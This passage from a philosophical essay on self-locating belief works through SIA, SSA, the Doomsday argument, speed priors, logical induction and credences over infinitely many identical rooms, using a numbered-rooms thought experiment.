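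The problem extends beyond imaginary theories. Isaacs and colleagues show that SIA favours a collection of a trillion independent universes over a single one by a factor of a trillion, whatever ordinary thing one has observed. They are unhappy with this result but don't consider it decisive against SIA. As they put it informally, the more people there are, the more likely it seems that you would be one of them. They endorse none of the rules they discuss and say that every precise theory they know of faces very serious objections.

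Someone who defers to the universal distribution may escape the objection. If T2 has a trillion people with your data and gives each an index of the same length, each index takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of having more people. *The Presumptuous Philosopher* itself proposed that using shorter indices for low numbers would leave T2 ahead by about 28 to 1. A commenter pointed out that this calculation omits the bits needed to mark where each number ends. Once those bits are included, extra copies can multiply a theory's weight by no more than a constant. In the numbered-rooms model, a single occupant has weight 1/3 and a trillion have a combined weight of almost 1, so T2 would be just under three times as likely as T1. But if the shortest programs give positions in space, and T2 packs observers more densely into the same space, the philosopher's conclusion returns.

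*Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty* defends the philosopher more directly, with a thought experiment in which someone tosses a fair coin in a universe of 10^36 observers. If it lands heads, everyone dies except a trillion people chosen at random, and if it lands tails, nobody dies. A survivor should be almost certain that it landed tails. The post claims that the philosopher's case is the same in every relevant way.

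Existing isn't quite like surviving the toss, because the survivor existed beforehand and was at risk. If T1 is true, nobody has died or narrowly escaped. To make the cases match, we would have to imagine a stock of possible people from which each universe draws its population, so that you were lucky to be drawn. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, considers such a story and finds it unhelpful even if we take it seriously. Perhaps each person can know without evidence that she exists, in which case her existence isn't evidence for anything, however the universe selected its population.

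### Reading the number on the door

SSA avoids the philosopher's conclusion, but it gives a strange result when the woman opens her door. Suppose she finds a 7, which leaves one candidate in each world. On SIA that candidate has the same weight in both worlds, so her credence in heads rises from 10% to 50%. The numbered-rooms model also gives 50%, because room 7 has the same weight either way. On SSA, being in room 7 had probability 1/10 after heads and 1/90 after tails, so she must become 90% confident that a fair coin landed heads. If the builder filled the first ten rooms today and will toss the coin tomorrow to decide whether to fill eighty more, she must be 90% confident that tomorrow's toss will land heads.

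The *Doomsday argument* applies this reasoning to humanity. In Thomas's version, the total number of people who will ever live is equally likely to be 100 billion or 100 quadrillion. Under SSA, learning that you are the 70 billionth person multiplies the odds of early extinction by a million. Isaacs and colleagues describe a doomsday device with a one-in-a-million chance of going off in the year 2200. If survival would mean a future with billions of times as many people, SSA makes it almost certain that the device will go off.

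Bostrom replies in *Observation Selection Theory* that people with different information need not share a reference class. The woman who doesn't know her number belongs with the other occupants who don't know theirs, and her credence in heads is 50%. Once she reads that her number is 7, she belongs in a class of her own. Everyone in that class sees what she sees, whichever way the coin landed, so her credence stays at 50%.

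This removes the odd confidence about the toss, but it means that she doesn't update by Bayes' rule. With the door shut, she is 50% confident in heads and 56% confident that she will see a number from 1 to 10. If she sees a number in that range, she will still be 50% confident in heads, and if she sees a higher number, she will be certain of tails. So she expects her credence in heads to average 28% after she looks, and it is hard to see why she should stay at 50% until then. The reply also depends on being free to choose the reference class, which Dai counted as a serious problem. SIA avoids this problem because it ignores everyone who isn't a candidate.

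*Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* also gives a betting argument against the 50% answer. A coin decides whether someone makes a copy of you, and if they do, one of the two resulting people will later die. Specifying which of the two you are takes an extra bit, so you have 50% credence in being uncopied and 25% in being each of the pair. With these credences you accept two bets. The first gives the uncopied person 2 chocolate bars and takes 1.9 from each of the pair. The second takes half a bar from the person who will survive and gives a whole bar to the one who will die. After the death, specifying the survivor no longer takes an extra bit, so you give each of the two worlds 50% credence. You then accept a third bet, which takes 2 bars from the uncopied person and gives the survivor 2.1. Over all three bets, the uncopied person breaks even, the survivor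 loses 0.3 bars, and the person who dies loses 0.9.

The argument works against you only if you recalculate the length of your locating program after the death. A commenter replied that being alive is evidence that rules out one candidate and raises your credence in being uncopied to 2/3, so you should refuse the last bet. Another commenter noted that if the shortest program gives coordinates, each of the three people gets a credence of 1/3 from the start, so you should refuse the opening bet.

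### Deriving population weights from chance

Thomas doubts the usual motivation for SIA but reaches a similar rule from a principle about chance. We generally use known chances to set our credences when we know who and when we are. Thomas therefore holds that known chances fix a person's credence when the rest of her evidence leaves exactly one candidate in each possible world. In the building, she meets this condition only after she reads the number.

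Suppose she learned only that she was in room 7. There would be one candidate after heads and one after tails, so her credence in heads should be 50%. Before learning this, she must therefore have given equal credence to "heads and room 7" and "tails and room 7". Suppose instead she learned that either the coin landed heads and she is in room 7, or it landed tails and she is in room 53. There is again one candidate in each world, so her credence in heads should be 50%. The same reasoning applies to every pairing of a heads room with a tails room, so all hundred candidates must have equal credence, and her credence in heads must be 10%.

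This derivation implies that similar candidates deserve equal credence, rather than assuming it, since "tails and room 7" and "tails and room 53" must each get the same credence as "heads and room 7". It also avoids the conclusion of the Doomsday argument, because the chances apply after you learn your place in the order of births, so early extinction keeps its probability of one half.

The step with rooms 7 and 53 has the same form as Elga's third claim about Al, and someone who believes in unequal weights will reject it for the same reason. Room 7 has three binary digits and room 53 has six, so on the numbered-rooms model the same information would favour heads by 27 to 1. Thomas's principle therefore can't persuade someone who already thinks that short locating programs are evidence about who she is. But it makes her position look harder to accept, since she must depart from the known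 chance of a fair coin because one room number is shorter than another.

The derivation also applies only to hypotheses with known chances, as Thomas acknowledges. The laws of physics aren't usually decided by a toss, so the woman can accept a 10% credence in heads without agreeing with the presumptuous philosopher. But if a random event with known chances had decided between T1 and T2, Thomas's principle would make T2 a trillion times as likely.

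### Averaging over the rules

She may still be unsure which rule is right. If she is equally confident in SIA, SSA and the numbered-rooms model, she can average their credences in heads:

(0.10 + 0.50 + 0.44)/3 = about 0.35.

Or she can add up the weights in the table before turning them into credences. The totals are 11.7 for heads and 91.9 for tails, so heads gets only about 11%. This is close to SIA's own answer of 10%, because SIA supplies 100 of the 103.7 units of weight. But SIA's weight of 1 per candidate is a convention. If the weight were 1/90 per candidate, SIA alone would still give heads 10%, while the combined credence in heads would rise to 39%.

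Averaging the credences avoids this arbitrariness, and it follows from the earlier derivation of 1/n. If each rule is a hypothesis about the ideal credence, deferring to the ideal means adopting the expected value of that credence. She can weight the rules by her actual confidence in them instead of giving each a weight of one third. With 80% on SIA and 10% on each of the other two, her credence in heads is about 17%.

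The result depends on when she averages. If she averages before she sees the number on her door and then updates on finding a 7, her credence in heads becomes 69%. If she applies each rule to the 7 first and then averages, it is 63%. The figures differ because updating the average also makes her more confident in SSA, under which room 7 had a probability of 5.6%, compared with 2% under SIA. This shift makes sense if the rules are rival hypotheses about where people find themselves, but it is strange for a number on a door to support one rule over another if they are standards of rationality.

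Adding the weights is right if she instead believes that the ideal contains all three kinds of locating program at once. The universal distribution's sum then includes all their weights before anyone converts them into credences. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *UDASSA*, one advantage of including every kind is that no other sampling rule can beat the distribution's predictions by more than a factor that depends on that rule's complexity.

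But then she has to use weights that the programs could have. These can't total more than 1, so SIA's 10 and 90 are impossible. Suppose the SIA-like programs write every room number with seven binary digits, padding short numbers with zeros, and the three kinds of program are otherwise equally long. Each candidate gets 3^(-7) from the SIA-like programs, for a total of 0.005 for heads and 0.041 for tails. Adding the other two rows of the table gives 1.75 for heads and 1.97 for tails, so heads gets 47%. SIA now contributes the least instead of nearly everything. So 0.11 doesn't represent either kind of uncertainty. If her doubt is about which rule to follow, 0.35 is the better answer.

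She can make some decisions without settling the matter. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai describes a case in which counting copies gives a 0.91 probability of being in a universe where a "0" came up. If asked whether it did, he would still answer "no", because that answer provides for his survivors in nine times as many universes. In the building, if a charity receives a single payment of $100 when the occupants' shared guess is correct, heads and tails are equally good guesses, however many people make them. If each occupant instead receives $1 for a correct guess and they care about the group's total, they should guess tails, because a correct guess of tails earns $90 and a correct guess of heads earns $10.

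## Computable substitutes for the ideal prior

Instead of guessing at the ideal prior, the woman could replace it with something a machine can compute. Lopez-Wild gives a reason to do this in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*. Nobody is at fault for breaking a rule that no computable agent could follow, and a standard that everyone fails can't distinguish a careful planner from someone who relies on tea leaves. On this argument, she has no duty to use the ideal prior, though she may still approximate it. The replacement only has to be computable in principle. Lopez-Wild sets aside limits on time and memory, so a calculation that would take billions of years still counts as something she can do.

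### Stopping the search after a fixed time

The simplest substitute runs every program for a fixed number of steps, say a million, and treats the weights at that point as final. This calculation always ends, because a program can read at most a million symbols in a million steps, which leaves only finitely many programs to try. Neth describes a version that keeps only the shortest successful program. The length of that program converges to the true shortest length as the time limit grows without bound.

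A program that prints the woman's data D directly finishes much sooner than one that first simulates a building. If the search's time limit is high enough for the first but too low for the second, the search finds only programs that don't give her a location, so she has no weights for comparing the places she might be.

A step limit just high enough to produce an answer can be worse than one too low to produce any, because the answer may give the true location zero credence. Suppose in the numbered-rooms model a program needs 1,000 steps to simulate the building and 100 more for each door up to the right one. With a limit of 1,500 steps, the search reaches only rooms 1 to 5. Room 1 then gets a credence of 53%, and rooms 6 to 10 get zero. If the observer is in room 7, her logarithmic penalty is infinite, and no evidence can raise her credence in that room while she keeps that prior. With a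 limit of 2,000 steps, room 7 gets its usual 5%.

She can avoid the zeros by reserving some credence for programs that haven't finished. If she reserves 10% and divides it equally among the ten rooms, room 1 gets 49% and rooms 6 to 10 get 1% each. But the 10% is a guess, because no computable bound on the missing weight shrinks to zero.

The limit also makes her credences depend on her equipment. An occupant with a slightly faster computer would have the same evidence but a different opinion about room 7. Lopez-Wild reports Jennifer Carr's objection that theories for limited agents have no principled way to decide which limitations excuse an agent. David Thorstad replies that the fixed features of an agent's mind, such as working memory capacity, excuse her, and he accepts that what is rational then varies from person to person. That reply doesn't help much here, because the number of steps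 a person can run depends mostly on how much computing power she can afford.

Statisticians already use methods that can be seen as computable approximations to the universal distribution, such as *minimum description length*, which prefers the hypothesis that allows the shortest encoding of the data. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, observes that the power of such methods depends on the coding scheme. The woman would therefore have to choose a scheme for encoding rooms, which is roughly what she wanted to get from the ideal prior.

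In *Why Occam's Razor*, Standish replaces the universal machine with the observer's own way of attaching meanings to strings, and assumes that she always reaches a meaning in finite time. The weight of a meaning is the share of random strings that she would interpret as having it. This removes the halting problem, but all ten occupants interpret strings in the same way and have the same experience, so the rule gives a single weight for all of them.

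### Penalizing running time

A fixed limit treats a program that takes one step too many as if it never finished. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity charges for time gradually instead. If a program p of length |p| takes t steps to output a string x, its cost is

|p| + log2(t),

and Kt(x) is the lowest cost of any program for x. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit. A 100-bit program that takes 2^50 steps costs 150, so it loses to a 120-bit program that takes 2^10 steps and costs 130.

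The algorithm FAST searches for programs in order of |p| + log₂ t, where |p| is the program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it takes to output x. In phase i, FAST runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps, so in phase 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Each new phase doubles the number of steps for every program already included. A program outputs x in phase i exactly when |p| + log₂ t is at most i.

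Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, turned this search into a probability distribution, partly because the universal distribution gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant with a simpler formula:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(-|p|) / t over all programs p that output x.

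Schmidhuber's prior is the same, up to a constant factor, as the sum over programs p of 2^(-2|p|) / t, where |p| is the program's length and t is its running time, so it counts length twice.

Both priors have an error bound, which the ideal prior lacks. After k phases of FAST, the missing weight is at most 2^(-k) for Schmidhuber's prior and 2/(k + 1) for the variant. Guaranteeing that less than one millionth is missing takes 20 phases and about 40 million steps for Schmidhuber's prior. For the variant, it takes about two million phases, and the number of steps has more than 600,000 digits.

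The woman needs more than this, because the weight of her data is tiny. If Schmidhuber's prior gives D a weight of 2^(-100), getting within one per cent of it takes 107 phases, or about 3 × 10^34 steps. A computer that runs 10^18 steps a second would need about a billion years. A weight of 2^(-100) is also a high estimate, because Hutter guessed that the shortest program for known physics is about 2,000 bytes, or 16,000 bits, and Schmidhuber's prior would count that length twice.

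The speed priors predict sequences well when some program generates them in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. If the sequence involves no chance, the number of errors that either prior makes grows only with the logarithm of the length. Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for their own prior when chance is involved, but leave the question open for Schmidhuber's. They contrast this approach with an earlier method by Vladimir Vovk, which requires choosing a time limit in advance and can fail on sequences that take longer to generate.

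These results are about predicting the next symbol in a sequence. The woman can't use them to work out which of ten people with identical sequences she is, so she has to look at how the priors weight the programs that locate each person.

### Late and distant observers

If every locating program simulates the whole building before it selects a room, the running time is about the same for all ten rooms, so it cancels out and the variant agrees with the numbered-rooms model. Schmidhuber's prior doesn't agree with that model, because on the three-symbol machine each extra digit now divides a room's weight by 9 instead of 3. The credences change again if a program can simulate the rooms one after another and stop at the right one, because room 10 takes ten times as long as room 1.

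| Room | Numbered-rooms model | Variant, rooms simulated in order | Schmidhuber's prior, whole building simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 73% | 78% |
| 2 | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| 7 | 5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

So a detail of how the program runs that doesn't affect its output can raise her credence in room 1 from 45% to 73%.

Computing time similarly reduces the weight of late observers. Suppose everyone in the building wakes in the same state on a thousand successive mornings, and every morning's index has the same length. To reach a given morning, a program has to simulate all the earlier ones, so under the variant a morning's weight is inversely proportional to its number. The woman should be about 13% confident that it is the first morning, and the first 24 mornings together should get half of her credence. If she gave every morning equal credence, those 24 would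 get 2.4%.

The universal distribution also tends to favour early dates, because their numbers are usually shorter, but some late dates have short descriptions too, such as step 2^1000 of a simulation. A speed prior removes this exception, because reaching that step takes at least 2^1000 steps, which adds a penalty of at least 1,000 bits.

Distance matters only if it changes the amount of computation. In a world that grows outward from a point at a constant speed in three dimensions, the volume after T steps is proportional to T^3, and the total computation so far is proportional to T^4. The world takes ten times as long to reach ten times the distance, so simulating the first observer there takes about 10,000 times as much computation, a penalty of about 13 bits. But two observers who live at the same date, in a world that the program simulates in full, take the same amount of computation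 however far apart they are.

Penalizing computation time gives a quick answer to the problem of Boltzmann brains. Filan and colleagues prove that strings that take more than t steps to compute have a combined probability of at most 1/t. By the same reasoning, if Boltzmann brains appear only after 2^2000 steps, their combined weight is at most 2^(-2000), leaving aside the code for the world, which all observers share. An ordinary observer with a 300-bit locating program that takes 2^400 steps has a weight of 2^(-700), which is more than the brains' combined weight, however many there are and however many match her data.

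In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber argues that the prior should take computing time into account. His argument depends on imagining a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes with limited resources and so uses the most efficient method, FAST. The most likely instance of an observer is then the one that takes the least time to compute. This also implies that the chance of our universe lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(-n), unless its early states were unusually hard to compute. The result resembles the Doomsday argument but doesn't involve counting people. Schmidhuber also predicts that a short, fast pseudo-random generator determines the timing of radioactive decays, and he suggests looking for the pattern.

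Someone who accepts this picture has a reason to think that running time is relevant to who she is. Without that reason, the time penalty is only a way to make the sums computable, and the table shows how much it can change the answer. A speed prior is therefore better described as an alternative to the universal distribution than as an approximation to it.

Changing the machine also alters a speed prior more than it alters the universal distribution. In the universal distribution, a translating program changes each weight by at most a constant factor. For speed priors, Filan and colleagues assume only that one machine can imitate another with a polynomial increase in running time. If the imitation squares the running time, a candidate that took 2^40 steps now takes 2^80, and one that took 2^50 takes 2^100. Based on time alone, the odds favoring the faster candidate rise from about a thousand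 to one to about a million to one, and no constant limits the change for slower programs.

### Mixing a short list of locating rules

A third substitute doesn't search for programs at all. The woman averages over a short list of rules for weighting her candidates, as she could when comparing the two worlds. If c_j is her confidence in rule j, and that rule gives room i a credence of r_j(i), then

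credence in room i = the sum of c_j × r_j(i) over all the rules on her list.

Suppose she is 60% confident that the ideal prior follows the visible room numbers, as in the numbered-rooms model, which gives room 1 a probability of 0.45. For the other 40%, her ignorance is symmetric across the rooms, so she assigns each one a probability of one tenth. Her credence in room 1 is then 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.31.

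| Room | Calculation | Credence in each room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.6 × 1/60 + 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.05 |

She can calculate this by hand. Her credence in any room is at least c_j times the credence that rule j gives it, so her logarithmic penalty exceeds that rule's by at most log2(1/c_j) bits. Whichever room is hers, this limit is 0.74 bits for the room-number rule and 1.32 bits for equal credence, and her average excess is smaller.

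| Her credences | Expected penalty if the ideal follows the numbers | If her ignorance is symmetric | With 60% and 40% on the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture | 2.63 | 3.59 | 3.01 |
| The numbered-rooms model alone | 2.50 | 4.16 | 3.16 |
| One tenth for each room | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

The mixture is the best choice by her own judgment, as an average of this kind always is. It also lets her use a suspicion that is too weak to act on alone. For example, if she thinks that small numbers probably have short codes, she can give that idea some weight without relying on it entirely.

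She can also update the mixture's weights from what she observes. If she opens the door and finds a 1, her confidence that the ideal prior follows the numbers rises from 60% to 87%. If she finds a 7, it falls to 43%. She can use the updated weights the next time she wakes in such a building.

### How a list of rules can mislead

The guarantee covers only the rules on the list, and people tend to list the rules that come to mind. People are unlikely to think of "the occupant whose position is the remainder when the code for the building is divided by eleven", but a very short program on a universal machine might pick out that person. The rules people do think of often come from the debate they are trying to settle. Someone who lists only positions in space and random draws, for instance, will get some compromise between SIA and SSA, and it would be a mistake to treat that result as independent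 support for either.

The problem shows up when her credences change after she spends another ten minutes thinking of rules. She may also list the same idea twice. Suppose she divides her confidence equally between the room numbers and symmetric ignorance, so her credence in room 1 is 0.275. Then she adds "distance from the left-hand end", which in this building gives the same weights as the room numbers. If she weights the three items equally, her credence in room 1 rises to 0.33, although she has learned nothing.

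Giving symmetric ignorance a large share offers some protection, because that share covers all the rules she hasn't thought of. Her 40% should therefore reflect how often short lists like hers omit the right rule, but nobody has a record of that for locating programs.

The other danger is that she can steer the result by her choice of description, since anyone who wants a particular conclusion can usually find a natural-sounding description that supports it. If the builder had numbered the doors from 0 to 9, the same 60/40 mixture would give the first two rooms 0.23 each instead of 0.31 and 0.13. The argument about the two-layer computer has the same weakness, since thick hardware came out ahead only because observers were described by position.

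This kind of steering shows when a harmless relabeling changes the answer, or when someone describes observers by position in one puzzle and by sampling in the next. The woman can guard against it by writing down her rules and their shares before she knows what they imply. She can also repeat the calculation with the doors renumbered. If room 1 gets 0.31 one way and 0.23 the other, the difference shows roughly how much of her answer came from the labels. Averaging the two is more honest than picking one.

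### Being unsure about mathematics

Both the mixture and the earlier derivation of equal credence let the woman be unsure of the ideal's weights, which ordinary probability theory doesn't obviously allow. Once she has chosen a universal machine, each weight is a mathematical fact, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *Logical Induction* (2016) why a perfect Bayesian can't be unsure of such facts. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. A claim must be at least as probable as any claim that implies it, so she must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

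An agent who is certain of all mathematics is certain of the weight of every room. An agent who is certain only of what the standard axioms prove has slightly more freedom, because those axioms leave some facts about halting open. But every true claim that a room's weight exceeds some fraction can be proved by running the programs that supply the weight. She would therefore know that each weight is at least its true value, and could wonder only whether it was larger. Lack of time to check could not leave her 60% confident in one list of weights.

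Dropping the requirement until someone has proved the implication leaves open what the probabilities should be in the meantime, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out. Their proposal, *logical induction*, treats the probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and the share's price on day n is the reasoner's credence in the claim that day. A slow process of deduction proves theorems one at a time, while traders buy and sell. Roughly, a *logical inductor* is any series of prices against which no trading strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such prices.

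The condition corrects many kinds of bad reasoning before a proof is found. For example, a market could have ten shares, one for each room, that pay $1 if their room has the greatest weight on the woman's machine, with a fixed rule for ties. If the prices kept adding up to $1.20, a trader could sell one of each, pay out $1 and keep the difference. If small room numbers regularly won in similar problems, traders would buy the share in room 1 until its price reflected this. If no fast method could predict the winner, the prices should settle near 10 cents, just as a logical inductor learns to give about 10% to the claim that a late digit of pi is a 7.

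This justifies equal credence better than symmetry does, because the 10% can be corrected by any pattern that a fast strategy could exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. The derivation of equal credence had to assume a similar deference to the ideal prior.

Deduction eventually settles each digit of pi, but it may never settle which of two rooms has the greater weight, because a short program for the room that is behind might still halt. The traders in logical induction may therefore never be paid for bets on that question. The method is better suited to questions that a finite computation can settle, such as which room would be ahead after a search of 2^60 steps. A person who can't run that search could use logical induction to estimate its outcome.

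Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors "strictly dominate the universal semimeasure in the limit". The universal semimeasure is M, the two-symbol version of the universal distribution. Dominance means that there is a positive constant c such that, in the limit, a logical inductor gives every string at least c times the probability that M gives it. The dominance is strict because no constant works in the opposite direction, so on some strings the inductor's probability exceeds M's by as large a factor as one likes.

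The theorem holds in the limit, so it concerns the values that the prices approach over unlimited time. A computer can work out the prices on any given day, but no algorithm computes these limiting values. The constant may also be extremely small, so the inductor and the universal distribution can give very different odds between two rooms without contradicting the theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, doesn't decide what to think about, and gains its good properties only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Their work explains how doubt about the weights can be reasonable, but someone with an hour to decide about one building couldn't use the algorithm.

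### Computable priors need not converge

Neth argues that two defenses of the ideal prior can't be used together. Its defenders usually say that enough data will make all versions of the prior agree, so the arbitrary choice of universal machine doesn't matter, and they answer the worry that the prior is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations.

The argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963, which resembles the proof that no algorithm computes M. For any computable prior, a computer can generate a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the prior gives the lower probability. The prior gives each symbol in this sequence a probability of at most one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Every computable prior rules out some computable sequence in this way, and different priors can rule out different ones. The theorem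 that predictions converge requires the two priors to agree on which events have probability zero, so it doesn't apply to priors that differ in this respect.

Two priors can move further apart as they are updated on the same data. For example, one prior might treat every symbol as the toss of a fair coin, while another gives half its credence to the fair coin and half to an endless row of zeros. After ten zeros, the first still gives 50% to another zero, while the second gives 99.95%, and further zeros widen the gap. According to a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that Neth cites, if one prior gives positive probability to something that a second rules out, the first prior must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same data.

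The woman would therefore have to choose which machine to approximate and how to approximate it. Both choices would be arbitrary, and data might never correct them. If all acceptable approximations had to agree about what is impossible, they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, but the point of the universal distribution was that it could learn any computable pattern.

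Neth considers the reply that an agent's real probabilities are the uncomputable ones and that approximations are only tools for reporting them. He doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, because it seems able to represent and act on only computable ones. His doubt is plausible, but it depends on what it takes to have a given prior, which he leaves open.

This argument doesn't strictly apply to logical induction, because logical induction isn't a single fixed prior and its limit is uncomputable. But if the inductor has to predict each symbol after a set number of days, its predictions are computable, and the same method can be used to construct a sequence that it predicts badly.

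The dilemma is less serious for the ten rooms because it concerns predictions about an unlimited range of possible sequences, whereas the woman has a finite list of candidates and knows what each of them would observe. If she uses the 60/40 mixture and another occupant reverses the weights, evidence like the hourly chime can still bring them to near agreement. But if an occupant's time-limited search gave room 1 a credence of zero, the same chimes would never raise it.

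## Why equal credence fails over infinitely many candidates

Suppose the builder never stops, so the building has a room for every whole number. Every occupant wakes in the same state. The woman knows this, so she has infinitely many candidate rooms, although each room's number is finite.

With ten rooms, equal credence gave each one a tenth, and with a million rooms it would give each one a millionth. With infinitely many rooms, no shared credence p works. If p is above zero, enough rooms will add up to more than 1. For example, if p is one billionth, the first two billion rooms have a combined credence of 2. If p is zero, the problem is *countable additivity*, which requires her credence in being in some room to equal the sum of her credences in the separate rooms. An endless sum of zeros is zero, but she is certain that she is in one of the rooms, so the sum must be 1. Therefore no countably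 additive distribution can be uniform over an infinite list.

### The argument from ignorance fails too

In the ten-room building, the woman derived equal credence from her ignorance of the ideal prior's weights, so she might hope that the same ignorance will give her some usable answer here. Let q_1, q_2, q_3 and so on be the weights that the ideal gives to the rooms, scaled to add up to 1. If her ignorance is symmetric, every room has the same expected weight e, and

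1 = E[q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + ...] = e + e + e + ...

The right-hand side is zero if e is zero and infinite if e is positive. It is never 1.

Since the weights add up to 1, some finite stretch of rooms starting from room 1 must hold at least half of the total. She doesn't know how long that stretch is, but she can choose a number n so large that she is 90% confident the first n rooms hold at least half. The expected weight of those rooms is then at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If all rooms had the same expected weight, the first 3n rooms would have an expected weight of at least 1.35, which is more than the total of 1. So however little she knows about programs, she has to expect more weight in some rooms than in others. Being unsure which universal machine to use doesn't change this, because averaging over machines gives another list of weights that adds up to 1.

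Both versions assume that her opinions about the lists of weights are countably additive, which someone could deny. If they aren't, she could be certain that the ideal prior puts all its weight on a single room, while giving zero credence to each particular room being the one. Then no n would make her 90% confident, and every room would have an expected weight of zero without contradiction.

But symmetric ignorance means that her opinions stay the same however she relabels the candidates, and an infinite list allows relabellings that move every room at once. She can give the odd rooms the numbers 3, 6, 9, ... and the even rooms the remaining numbers. If this changes none of her opinions, the odd rooms together have the same expected weight as the multiples of three. Another relabelling swaps the odd rooms with the even ones, so the odd rooms must have an expected weight of 1/2. A third rotates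 three groups: the multiples of three, the numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by three, and those that leave 2. These groups must therefore have equal expected weights, which makes the weight of the multiples of three 1/3. The odd rooms would then have an expected weight of both 1/2 and 1/3. The argument adds at most three quantities at a time, so giving up countable additivity doesn't avoid the contradiction.

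In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) use an argument of this form against the principle that credences should stay the same under every such rearrangement of observers. The principle requires certainty that the number of observers is finite, which they consider a decisive reason to reject it. Someone ignorant of an ideal over an infinite list can therefore keep at most part of the symmetry.

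### Why infinite worlds need a rule

She could decide to have no credences over an infinite list. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, shows how much she would lose by doing so. On standard Big Bang cosmology, if space is flat or open and has the simplest overall shape, it is infinite and contains infinitely many planets. Random processes such as the evaporation of black holes have a tiny chance of producing a brain in any given state. In a large enough world, every observation that a human being could make is therefore made by some brain.

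One theory of this kind might put the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin, which is what astronomers measure, and another might put it at 3.1. On both theories, it is practically certain that somebody observes 2.7. If the evidence is only that somebody observes 2.7, it is equally probable on both theories, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the odds between them unchanged. Observation could then never favour one such theory over another. Assuming that our senses are accurate doesn't help much, because chance also produces small regions that really are at 2.7 kelvin, with observers who measure them correctly.

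The useful evidence is that *we* observe 2.7. To say how probable this is on each theory, we need a rule about which observers we might be. Bostrom uses the self-sampling assumption, on which the probability is the fraction of observers who see 2.7. That fraction is large on one theory and tiny on the other, so the measurement strongly favors the first. But he sets infinite domains aside by assuming that the number of observers is finite. In an infinite world, where a rule is most needed, infinitely many observers see 2.7 and infinitely many see something else, so the fraction is undefined and his rule doesn't yet apply.

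### Giving every room a credence of zero

The statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected countable additivity. He thought we can imagine a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number, so the mathematics should allow one. He required only *finite additivity*, which means that the probabilities of any finite number of mutually exclusive cases add up to the probability that one of them occurs. As Lopez-Wild describes, every ticket in the lottery then has probability zero, and so does every finite set of tickets, while any set that leaves out only finitely many tickets has probability 1.

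Giving every room a credence of zero keeps the symmetry between any two rooms, but it makes the woman certain that her number is above a billion, and equally certain that it is above any other number anyone mentions. Her logarithmic penalty is also infinite in every room, because she gave zero credence to whichever number she finds on the door.

She can also lose money for certain. Suppose a man wakes in a second endless building, and a ticket pays $1 if her room number is lower than his. The two buildings are alike, so she values the ticket at 50 cents and sells one at that price. Then she opens her door and sees that she is in room 7. Her number is lower than his unless he is in one of rooms 1 to 7, and she gives those rooms a combined credence of zero. She now thinks the ticket is worth $1, so she buys it back for 99 cents and loses 49 cents. The same would have happened with any other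 number, so she could have predicted the loss before she opened the door.

The repair also leaves her with credences she can't compute. Lopez-Wild proves that no probability which is finitely but not countably additive is computable on a *countably generated* collection of sets, meaning one built up from a list of basic sets such as the single rooms. To see why, suppose a program reads, room by room, whether each room is in a set, and has to print the set's probability to within 1/4. If the set is the whole building, the right answer is 1, so the program must eventually print a number close to 1. By then it has read about only finitely many rooms, say 500. If the set had contained only those 500 rooms, the program would have read the same things and printed the same number, but the right answer would have been 0. A program that reads about more rooms before answering makes the same mistake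 on a larger finite set.

Nobody can write down in full a probability that gives equal credence to infinitely many candidates. The proof that one exists relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't show how to construct it. Lopez-Wild concludes that coherent, computable credences must be countably additive. De Finetti's lottery is not countably additive, so adopting it as a new standard doesn't help someone who turned to equal credence because the ideal prior is uncomputable.

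The theorem depends on how the program receives the set. The choice of topology settles what counts as partial information about a set, and Lopez-Wild calls it the obvious choice point in the proof. If the woman asks only about sets with finite descriptions, such as "all rooms above 500" or "every third room", a short program can print 1 for the first and 1/3 for the second. Natural answers such as 1/3 come from the order of the rooms, which is a separate assumption. Finite additivity doesn't supply them, since de Finetti's rules allow the odd rooms, for example, to have any probability from 0 to 1.

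### Infinitesimal probabilities

An *infinitesimal* is a quantity greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. Some consistent number systems contain both infinitesimals and infinite whole numbers. If K is one of these infinite numbers, the woman can give each room a credence of 1/K. She then rules out no room, and she considers being in room 2 or room 7 exactly twice as likely as being in room 7.

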